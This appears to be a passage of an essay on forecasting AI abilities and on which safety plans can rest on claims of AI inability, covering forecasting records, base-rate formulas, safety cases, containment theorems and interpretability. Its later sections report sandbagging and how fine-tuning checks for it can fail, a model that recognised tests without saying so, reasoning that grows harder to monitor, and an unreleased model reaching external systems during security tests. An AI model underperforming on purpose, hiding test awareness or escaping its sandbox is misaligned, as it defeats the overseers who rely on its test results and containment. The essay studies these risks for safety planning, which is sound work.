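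A survey avoids the second problem because it includes people who would never have published a forecast. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. Of these, 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said later. No such computer existed in 2022, so more than half of them were too optimistic, though far less so than the famous quotations from that period suggest.

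Since about 2022 the errors have mostly gone the other way. In that year a forecasting tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about dangers to humanity and the technologies behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

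| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The forecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the real figure was 0.01 million, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Across all the tournament's questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

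People who had a recent trend to work from did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who predicted AI test scores for the end of 2025. Half of them expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They were close on a test of machine-learning research, slightly too high on programming, too low on using a computer, and 20 points too low on cybersecurity. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

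Early experts expected human-level AI too soon, and recent forecasters expected particular milestones too late. This record supports widening the range of each forecast, not moving every forecast in one direction. Armstrong and colleagues expect large errors because experts judge well when a task repeats and they quickly find out whether they were right, and neither is true of forecasting human-level AI. They also distinguish "grind", which is progress that comes reliably from more work, from "insight", which needs a new idea. Their example of insight, in 2014, was solving the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone would predict when that would happen. They advise splitting a forecast into parts and putting the parts into a simple model.

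### If the argument might be wrong

Conceptual arguments usually conclude that something is impossible, but a forecaster has to allow for the chance that the argument is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to do this for reports on very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

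P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X | A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious mistake and that, if it does, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The reader's estimate should then be slightly over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

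For an argument that X is impossible, P(X | A) is zero, so the first term disappears. Suppose a forecaster is 10 percent confident that the argument is sound, and would give the ability a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years if it were unsound. The forecast should be 0.9 × 50 = 45 percent. At 50 percent confidence it falls to 25 percent, and at 90 percent to 5 percent. A forecast of 0.1 percent would require 99.8 percent confidence in the argument. If the forecaster's 50 percent already took the argument into account, it should not be lowered again, because that would count the argument twice.

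Few arguments deserve 99.8 percent confidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many papers with serious mistakes are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly small ones. Philosophical arguments, which experts have disputed for decades, are presumably less reliable than these papers.

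They suggest estimating separately whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model built from it fits the case, and whether the calculations are correct. This is a good way to handle arguments against AI that start from mathematics. Gödel's theorem is proven, and Lucas's steps are easy to follow. The doubtful part is the model, which treats a mind as a reasoner that can always tell when a system is consistent. If the theory gets 99 percent, the model 10 percent and the reasoning 99 percent, the whole argument gets 9.8 percent. However certain the theorem is, the argument can't be more probable than its weakest part. The same is true of the argument from the theorem by van Rooij and colleagues, where the weak part is the step from arbitrary data to human behaviour.

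Some arguments have no effect on a forecast, however convincing they are. The chance that a machine will give perfect answers is the same whether or not Searle's argument is sound. Someone who puts that chance at 50 percent in either case, and is 60 percent convinced by Searle, gets 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 50 percent.

Two independent arguments count for more than one. If each has a 10 percent chance of being sound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, and a 50 percent forecast falls to 40.5 percent. But Lucas's and Penrose's arguments both assume that people can trust their own mathematical reasoning. Anyone who rejects that premise rejects both, so together they should count for little more than one. The same formula applies to arguments that an ability will arrive. Someone with 10 percent confidence in a proof that it is certain to arrive within ten years should raise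 a 50 percent forecast to 55 percent.

### After a long failure

Many hardness observations come down to a long record of failure. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, turns such a record into a probability. It treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and at the start it considers all values of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance that the next *m* years all fail too is

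(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1) = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1),

because each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. The chance of at least one success within *m* years is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After ten years of failure, the chance of success in the next ten is 10/21, or 48 percent. After seventy years it is 10/81, or 12 percent.

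Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and as cheaply. By 2020, researchers had failed for 64 years, counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. The rule gives a 20 percent chance of success by the end of 2036.

Davidson thinks this is too high, because Laplace's rule starts from a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. In 1956 it would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 91 percent chance of building AGI within ten years. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the 91 percent becomes 99 percent, and if each trial is two years, it becomes 83 percent.

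Davidson solves this by choosing a more sensible chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, the chance of success within *m* years after *n* failures becomes *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), and Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. To choose the chance for AGI, he compared it with other ambitious projects and inventions. Among eleven large scientific and technical achievements he listed, the median took 75 years. He settled on 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and stressed that these were rough judgements. With 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4 percent.

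With this starting point, the long failure barely changes the forecast. In 1956 the formula would have given a 5.1 percent chance of success in the first 16 years, and after 64 years of failure it gives 4.2 percent for the next 16. Anyone who expected AGI to be very hard learns little from the failure to build it in the twentieth century. Allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible also makes little difference. If Davidson puts the probability of impossibility at 20 percent in 1956, the failures up to 2020 raise it only to 23 percent, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2 to 3.2 percent.

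Counting calendar years treats 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, as equal to 2020, when many thousands did. Davidson therefore also makes a forecast that counts a new trial each time the total researcher-years spent on AI grow by 1 percent, and he assumes that each trial is equally likely to produce AGI. American research in general grew by about 4.3 percent a year, but Davidson estimates that AI research grew by about 11 percent. At that rate, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as an ordinary year of research. The 64 years of failure become about 160 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. The chance of success by 2036 is then 40/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1), or 8 percent. The extra future trials raise the forecast by more than the extra failures lower it.

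He also counts increases in the computing power used to train the largest system, because many researchers think this drives progress. Computing power has grown much faster than the number of researchers, and his central estimate by this count is 15 percent. The estimate is this high partly because he gives half the weight to starting the count much later, since attempts with computers that were far too weak may not tell us much. He combines all three counts with a 10 percent initial chance that AGI is impossible and arrives at about an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

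The Riemann hypothesis shows how misleading it can be to forecast from the number of years a problem has gone unsolved. When Litt said "obviously not" in July 2025, mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 166 years. Laplace's rule gave a 2/169 chance, or 1.2 percent, of a proof within two years, and the proof came in sixteen months. The count of years didn't reflect that people were about to try in a new way, with thousands of automated attempts in a few days.

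Davidson deliberately bases his forecast only on the amount of effort and the lack of success. The forecast would be the same whether the best program of 2020 could barely play checkers or could do nearly every office job. He therefore offers it as a starting point that forecasters should adjust based on what AI can do. Forecasters in December 2026 have far more evidence about that than he had in March 2021.

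### When a model fails a test

Test results are the most common evidence of this kind. How far a failed test should move a forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the failure under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose a forecaster thinks an ability is equally likely to be two years away or twenty, and today's best model fails a test of it. The failure was certain if the ability is twenty years away and 90 percent likely if it is two years away. The ratio is 0.9 to 1, so the chance that the ability is two years away falls from 50 percent to 0.9/(0.9 + 1), or about 47 percent.

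The 90 percent is an assumption, but the history of benchmarks suggests it is about right for a test only recently given to models. According to Epoch AI, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2 to 40.7 percent in about a year. On the disguised Blocksworld problems, scores rose from almost zero to over half in a few months. Success could be anywhere from a few months to twenty years away for a model that scores near zero.

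A critic who finds ten puzzles that defeat the same model has probably found the same weakness ten times. If a single improvement would fix all ten, together they should lower the chance of "two years" from 50 to about 47 percent, roughly as much as one failure with a likelihood ratio of 0.9. Ten independent failures, each with that ratio, would lower it to 26 percent.

A lack of progress is better evidence that an ability is far off than a low score is. Suppose scores have not moved through three generations of models, although companies wanted them to and spent much more on each generation. That might have a 30 percent chance if the ability is two years away and a 90 percent chance if it is twenty years away. If the two timelines seemed equally likely before, the chance of two years falls from 50 to 25 percent. This is one reason to take slow progress in robotics more seriously than a new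 list of trick questions.

The same calculation applies when experts say they see no way to solve a problem. Maynard saw "no pathway" to the Riemann hypothesis a hundred days before the proof, and the Go programmers of 1997 saw none to a strong program, which was nineteen years away. If experts usually see no pathway until shortly before somebody finds one, their saying so doesn't help much in judging whether a solution is two years away or twenty. Their descriptions of what the solution will require are more useful, because a forecaster can check whether anyone is working on those requirements.

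### When a theorem blocks one route

A formal bound doesn't weaken when methods improve, but it affects only the methods it covers. Suppose a forecaster gives an ability a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years: a 30 percent chance that a particular design gets there first and a 20 percent chance that something else does. Then somebody proves that this design can never have the ability.

Subtracting the full 30 points, which gives a forecast of 20 percent, assumes that the people who would have succeeded with the blocked design do nothing else for the rest of the ten years. If half of them would have found another way in time, the forecast is 20 + 15 = 35 percent. If the theorem doesn't apply to a slightly changed design, the forecast could be close to 50 percent.

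How quickly people move to another route varies a lot. Minsky and Papert published their theorems about perceptrons in 1969, and researchers had no widely convincing way to train deeper networks until 1986. Merrill and Sabharwal published their limit on a single pass through a transformer in 2022, and two years later OpenAI released a model that got around it by writing out long chains of thought. The second change was easy because it kept the same kind of network, the same chips and the same staff. It also helped that models were already writing out intermediate steps before anyone proved how much this added to their power.

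A bound that applies to every possible method deserves much more weight. No program that sorts by comparisons alone can guarantee to sort fifty items with fewer than 215 comparisons, so a forecaster can put the chance of one at practically zero. A forecaster can be almost as sure that no program will accurately predict the detailed weather for a particular afternoon three months ahead, though that limit comes from measurement and not from a theorem about programs. Such limits rarely concern the abilities people argue about. Before using one to push back a timeline, a forecaster should check that the ability requires the task it rules out, since beating a Go champion did not require perfect play.

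### A case that mixes the kinds

The most popular current argument for long timelines combines all three kinds of claim. Its proponents say that language models fail at puzzles children can solve, and need far more examples than people do to learn something new. They also say that each word a model writes is another chance to go wrong, so long tasks are beyond it, and that models only predict text and do not understand it. Proponents conclude that AGI will need a fundamentally different method, so it must be a long way off.

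This mixture is persuasive because its parts seem to support each other, but they are much weaker separately. The failed puzzles don't show that AI will never succeed, and they aren't evidence for the point about understanding, since it doesn't predict that a model will fail any puzzle. The failures have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so they should barely move a forecast. The formula for compounding errors covers only systems that cannot notice and correct their mistakes. The point about understanding lowers the forecast only if a lack of understanding limits performance, and even then only for language models. The need for many examples is the strongest part, because it has lasted through several generations of models.

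The remaining step is from "a new paradigm" to "a long way off". *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes this step while granting the rest. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years has an even chance of lasting another *t*. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the next invention of that size has a 50 percent chance of arriving within nine years. Under the usual form of the law, the chance of arrival within *m* years is *m*/(*t* + *m*), which gives 3/12, or 25 percent, for the next three years. An advance as large as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, has a 25 percent chance of arriving within about five years.

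This formula is almost the same as Laplace's and has the same weakness, since the only information it uses about the subject is how long people have been waiting. The result also depends on which landmarks are chosen. The post lists none between 1967 and 2010, so someone who applied the law in 1990 would have expected a much longer wait than someone who applied it in 2012. Astral Codex Ten replies that the law probably overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI itself will soon speed up the work.

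A new paradigm also needs time to mature. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. The post argues that most of this time went into building larger models, and that companies which already own huge data centres could skip that stage. It also predicts that these companies would switch within a few months if their present methods stopped improving, but gives no data for this. The history of perceptrons shows that such a switch can take much longer, although no company in 1969 had billions of dollars depending on a solution.

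These pieces are enough for a rough forecast of AGI within ten years if current methods fall short. Suppose a new paradigm takes five years to mature, so it has to appear within the next five. By Lindy's law, the chance of that is 5/14, or 36 percent. If only half of such paradigms would be enough for AGI, the chance of AGI within ten years is 18 percent. If new paradigms mature in one year instead of five, it is 25 percent.

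A forecaster might give AGI a 70 percent chance within ten years if current methods are enough and an 18 percent chance if they are not, and start out 40 percent sure that they are not. The forecast is then 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 18, or 49 percent. If an argument for long timelines raises the 40 percent to 80, the forecast falls to 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 18, or 28 percent. To justify that change, the evidence would have to be six times as likely if current methods fall short as it would be if they are enough. A few failed puzzles can't provide evidence nearly that strong.

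All of these inputs are guesses, and a reader who thinks AGI needs three new paradigms in a row will get a much lower number. But even a forecaster who is certain that current methods fall short gets 18 percent from these figures. To bring that below 0.1 percent, the forecaster would also have to be nearly certain that nobody will invent and develop a good enough replacement within ten years. Most of the failed forecasts from hardness observations relied on the same sort of prediction about methods that did not exist yet.

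## What safety plans can rest on each kind of claim

A claim that AI cannot do something needs stronger support in a safety plan than in a forecast. A forecaster who wrongly says an ability is ten years away can correct the forecast next year, but a company that releases a model because it supposedly lacks a dangerous ability may discover the mistake through the damage the model causes.

### The inability argument

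In industries such as nuclear power, railways and aviation, engineers write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI and sorts the possible arguments into four groups. It compares the AI system to a possible robber and the catastrophe to the theft of a diamond. One can argue that the diamond is safe because the possible robber is a baby who can't walk yet (inability), is in jail (control) or doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security company says it is safe (deference).

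An inability argument is a safety case that rests on the system being unable to cause the harm in question. In outline:

1. Causing the harm requires ability X.
2. Tests found that the system does not have X.
3. The system is therefore safe for this use.

If a developer can soundly argue that a system cannot do something dangerous, nobody has to guard the system or trust it. But testing directly whether a system can help someone build a weapon would be dangerous, so developers use proxy tasks, which are safer tasks chosen so that a system that fails them could not do the dangerous thing either.

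*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works this out in detail for cyberattacks. It starts from scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a technically competent person with no security expertise uses the AI to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. If the AI can't raise this person's performance to the level of an apprentice in cybersecurity, the developer concludes this scenario is not a concern. Developers should test at least the easiest attacks, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

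### How the premises fail

An attacker may cause the harm in a way the testers did not think of. Goemans and colleagues distinguish known kinds of attack, which developers can list and test for, from new kinds that AI makes possible, which developers can only watch for after release. Testers may also face commercial pressure to choose tasks that the system does badly.

Tests can also miss an ability the system already has if testers do too little elicitation. Elicitation means getting a system to perform at its best, for example by rewording the instructions, giving it tools or fine-tuning it (training it further on examples of the task). Claude began its attack on the weakened version of AES only after a researcher repeatedly encouraged it, so a tester who stopped at the first reply would have concluded that Claude couldn't do it.

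A system might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can check for this by fine-tuning the system on correct solutions written by people, because a system that has the ability will usually show it after a little training. Clymer and colleagues write that this check can fail if the examples are too few or too similar, if the system can do the task only by a method that people don't use, or if a sufficiently advanced system resists the training. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought existing models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging but expected the problem to matter more in later safety cases.

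Even an accurate test measures the system only as it was when tested. Users may later connect it to new tools or find better ways to organise its work, and the developer may train it further. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

These doubts add up. If the argument has five premises, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77 percent. If a failed premise leads to catastrophe one time in a hundred, the risk of catastrophe is 23 percent of 1 percent, or 0.23 percent. That exceeds the 0.1 percent that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit, so this argument would not be good enough by itself. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as true or false but suggest that future versions attach probabilities.

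### Expiry dates

A failed test shows only that a task was hard for one system with the methods available at the time, so an inability argument needs an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators approve a system for a limited period and then reassess it. They also recommend a margin of safety, which developers can measure by testing easier versions of the dangerous task.

Suppose a system scores 20 percent on a set of proxy tasks, experts put the danger level at 60 percent, and better tools have been adding about 5 points a month. At that rate the margin would last eight months, so a cautious developer might stop relying on the argument after four and test again. This assumes steady improvement, which is risky because scores can jump suddenly, as they did on the disguised Blocksworld problems.

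An event, such as the release of a much better tool for running AI agents, can also end the argument early. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies both kinds of deadline to the company's risk rules. OpenAI has to update it if a model's capabilities change materially, and review it at least every twelve months. Twelve months would be too long for most inability arguments at the present pace of AI progress.

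Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong for weak systems but poor for powerful ones. A system that could do half of the economy's mental work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and later ones would need other arguments, because systems would eventually cross the danger thresholds.

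### When companies could no longer rule it out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. Its policy requires them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had this ability. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks.

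The safeguards included tighter security and measures to stop the model from helping with such weapons. Anthropic called the decision precautionary and said it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed they were unnecessary. A lack of proof that the model was dangerous was no longer enough to release it under the weaker rules.

The same problem arose for a different ability in February 2026. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It had therefore committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

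OpenAI took a similar approach to cyberattacks. In December 2025 it was already planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A safety plan for Astra therefore can't rest on the claim that it is unable to carry out cyberattacks, and has to depend on control and trustworthiness instead.

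Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier run that trains a model by trial and error continues. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge at each level of AI and make it hard to argue as rigorously as in aviation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. Most of the measures it describes would still be useful if the model turned out to be more capable than the tests suggested. For example, models in training have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

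### When to prepare

A planner who doesn't know whether an ability will arrive can compare the burden of preparing with the harm of being caught unprepared. Suppose the burden is 1 unit, the harm is 50 units, and preparation prevents all of the harm. If the ability has probability *p* of arriving, the expected harm without preparation is 50*p*. The planner should prepare when this exceeds 1, which happens when *p* is above 2 percent.

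Suppose the planner is 90 percent confident in an argument that the ability is impossible, and would give the ability a 30 percent chance if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then 0.1 × 30 = 3 percent. The expected loss is 1.5 units, which is more than the 1 unit needed to prepare, so the planner should prepare even though the ability is probably impossible.

The next table shows how confident the planner must be in the impossibility argument to skip the preparations, if the forecast without that argument is still 30 percent.

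| Cost of being unprepared | Prepare if the probability is above | Confidence needed to skip preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 67% |
| 50 | 2% | 93.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Few conceptual arguments deserve even 93 percent confidence. An impossibility argument can therefore help decide which preparations for severe harms come first, but it can rarely justify making none. Clymer and colleagues recommend lower probability limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation, where a probability that is acceptable for minor damage is too high for the loss of an aircraft.

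The calculation does not justify preparing for every ability, since one with a 0.1 percent chance of arriving falls well below the 2 percent threshold. If preparation would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 4 percent, and the planner in the example should not prepare. People who agree about the probability can therefore disagree about whether to prepare, because they have different views of how much loss the safeguards would prevent.

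Waiting is also an option if preparation is quick and clear signs will appear well before the ability does. For example, a safeguard that takes three months to build can wait if those signs will appear a year in advance. But advances can surprise even experts, so planners should not count on them to provide a year's notice.

### What a theorem can support

A formal bound can support a safety plan if the theorem covers the system and causing the harm requires solving the problem instances that the theorem shows are hard. Cryptography comes closest to meeting these conditions, although no one has proved that its underlying problems are hard, and attackers can sometimes succeed without solving them.

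Theorems about transformers support a more modest plan, which is to monitor the model's written reasoning. A transformer has to write out long serial reasoning, so people or monitoring programs have text to check. The theorems don't guarantee that this text will be readable or honest, though, and they don't show how much harmful planning a transformer could do in a single pass, without writing it out.

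This support weakens as models do more without written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding contradicts the theorems, which limit what a network of fixed depth can do as the input grows. A plan based on written reasoning needs regular measurements of how much each new model can do without it, and therefore an expiry date.

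Conceptual arguments about what machines are support even less, because they don't limit what machines do. A chess program has no real desires, but it still moves its king out of check. A safety plan therefore can't rely on the argument that a program without real desires will never resist being switched off.

### Containment and the halting problem

Some researchers claim that safety itself is impossible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, journal version 2021), by Alfonseca and colleagues, makes the best-known argument of this kind. It assumes the best case, in which people can specify exactly in a programming language what counts as harm and how to prevent it. Even then, containing every possible program would require a checker that can tell, for any program and any input, whether running it would harm people.

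If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any given calculation ever finishes. We would write a program that performs the calculation and then does something harmful, so that it causes harm only if the calculation finishes, and run the checker on that program. But Turing proved that no algorithm can solve this problem, known as the halting problem, for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

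The proof is correct, but it covers only a checker that must give the right answer about every program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), which applies the same theorem to armed robots, notes that the theorem still allows an algorithm that gives the right answer for some inputs. One easy case is a program that always stops after a thousand steps. A checker could also refuse to run anything it can't prove harmless. It would be less useful because it would reject some harmless programs, but those rejections wouldn't make it less safe.

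Containment also doesn't always require prediction. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever try to delete a particular file. An operating system can still protect the file by refusing the deletion when a program attempts it.

Worst-case theorems deserve more weight in security than in forecasts of ability, because an intelligent adversary will look for the hard cases. A cautious checker, which rejects any model it can't prove harmless, avoids this problem in theory. But nobody knows how to prove that a neural network with billions of weights is harmless, so in practice the checker would reject every useful model. This is a serious difficulty, but better methods could overcome it, and it doesn't follow from Turing's theorem.

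Containment has failed in practice for more ordinary reasons. In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal security tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company responded by tightening its sandboxes (isolated environments for running models), network access and permissions. These repairs may not contain a much more capable system, but finding out will require attempts to break them.

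### A survey of impossibility results

In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected more than forty proofs of impossibility from logic, economics, control theory and AI. They think safety research should start from these limits and work towards current technology, because researchers who wait for each new system are left trying to catch up.

Their own table shows how much the results differ in how well they are proved. They mark the argument that a superintelligence can't be contained as proved. They mark the claim that AI is uncontrollable as only loosely proved, "under degenerate conditions", and the claim that people can't reliably interrupt an AI as unproved except under limited assumptions. The claim that AI decisions can't be explained is also unproved, and it relies on defining an explanation as a kind of proof, a much stricter standard than we apply to a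 doctor's explanation to a patient. A reader who sees only names such as "uncontrollability" and "unexplainability" would miss these differences.

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the results from logic rule out 100 percent guarantees of security. This is a sensible reading, so nobody should approve a dangerous system because its developer promises perfect safety, or design a safeguard that works only if another never fails. But aircraft have no 100 percent guarantee either, and engineers have made them very safe. A limit of 0.1 percent on the risk of catastrophe is compatible with all of these theorems.

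Other results in the survey show that several desirable properties can't all hold at once. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates satisfies every condition on a short list of reasonable ones. Countries still hold elections, using rules that break at least one condition. Similar theorems about fairness and ethics mean that AI designers will have to choose between conditions, and it helps to know this before building the system.

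### Alignment by agreement

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication it takes to align an AI with people's preferences. In the simplest case, a person, Alice, and a robot, Rob, exchange messages about one task. They start with different beliefs about which of *D* possible states the task is in, and each state has a value between 0 and 1. They succeed if their estimates of the expected value end up within ε of each other with probability greater than 1 − δ.

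Nayebi proves that perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power can do this with a number of messages roughly proportional to

*D* + 1/(ε²δ²).

With ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is only 10,000. But if 100 yes-or-no facts describe the task, *D* is 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is far too many messages to send. Limited computing power and unclear messages make the bound much worse.

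This formula is an upper bound, so it gives a number of messages that is enough for Alice and Rob, though a better procedure might use fewer. Evidence that alignment is hard has to come from a lower bound, and Nayebi proves one that rules out a general shortcut when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large.

The lower bound applies to real AI only if people must reach a separate agreement with it on each of an enormous number of unrelated tasks. But real preferences overlap a great deal. Someone who tells an assistant never to spend more than $100 without asking has settled what it should do in millions of situations. Starting beliefs matter too. Scott Aaronson showed earlier that if two agents begin with the same beliefs, the number of messages they need to agree doesn't depend on *D*. A model trained on human writing doesn't share all of a user's beliefs, but it presumably starts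 much closer to them than an arbitrary agent would.

Agreement is also neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Alice can work safely with a robot that disagrees with her if it stops when she tells it to, and two agents can agree on a plan that harms somebody else. Nayebi identifies conditions that make alignment more feasible, including ways to keep the number of states from exploding, and presents the bounds partly as a guide to what to avoid. The bounds are more useful as design advice than as a forecast that alignment will fail.

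### Difficulty in safety research

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has produced a different sort of discouraging claim, that a complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved difficult to reach. Anthropic's interpretability team had long sought such an account by breaking networks into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey explained that the team had shifted towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because of this difficulty. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

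Both teams reported that known methods had not achieved full understanding and that other work looked more useful for now. Neither had proved that full understanding is impossible. A planner therefore has good reason not to count on it in the next year or two, but little evidence about whether it will be achieved within ten years.

Part of the difficulty is telling a real explanation from a plausible one. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis ran many statistical tests without allowing for false alarms, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that popular interpretability methods can likewise produce convincing explanations of networks whose weights are random. It proposes treating each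 explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

Some less ambitious methods are already useful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe another's internal numbers in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain, although nothing in the training directly rewards it for being true. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which Claude recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. This helps inability arguments, because a model has to recognise a test before it can deliberately fail it. Lindsey says that some of Anthropic's monitors are now based on such tools,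 but that the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

The claim that full understanding is difficult may become outdated. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that he and other researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks jumble unrelated concepts together. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one well-known image network made sense to them. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent did. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons. In his preliminary audit of a newer model, with better tools, roughly 90 percent of what he examined had one main job, with each neuron's positive and negative responses counted separately. He calls this a working hypothesis, and knowing what each neuron responds to still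 falls short of knowing what the whole network will do.

Planners should handle this uncertainty differently depending on whether they fear the breakthrough or need it. If there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will fully explain a frontier model within five years, a safety plan that depends on that explanation has an 80 percent chance of failing. The research could still be an excellent investment. If success would be worth 50 times what the research costs, the research is worth funding as long as it has more than a 2 percent chance of producing that success.
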